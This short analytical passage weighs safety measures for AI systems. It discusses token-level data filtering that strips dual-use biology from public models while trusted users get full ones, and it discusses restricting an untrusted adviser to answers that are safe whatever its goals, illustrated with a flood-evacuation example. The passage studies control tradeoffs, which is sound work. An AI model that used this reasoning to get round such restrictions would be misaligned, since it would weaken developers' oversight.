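Restrictions on knowledge also remove legitimate uses. A vaccine laboratory may need some of the biology that a filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that some information has both good and bad uses, and suggests a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A developer could train the missing knowledge back into the filtered model with fairly few resources, while an outsider would still need many. The arrangement preserves the benefits for trusted users, but it relies on the developer's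 judgement of whom to trust.

If every answer on the list must be acceptable in every state, the list can exclude the most valuable advice. In the town that faces two kinds of flood, the wrong choice between "leave" and "stay" harms every household, so neither answer could be on a list that must be safe whatever the adviser's goals. The authorities would have to reject the forecast or trust the adviser to give it honestly.
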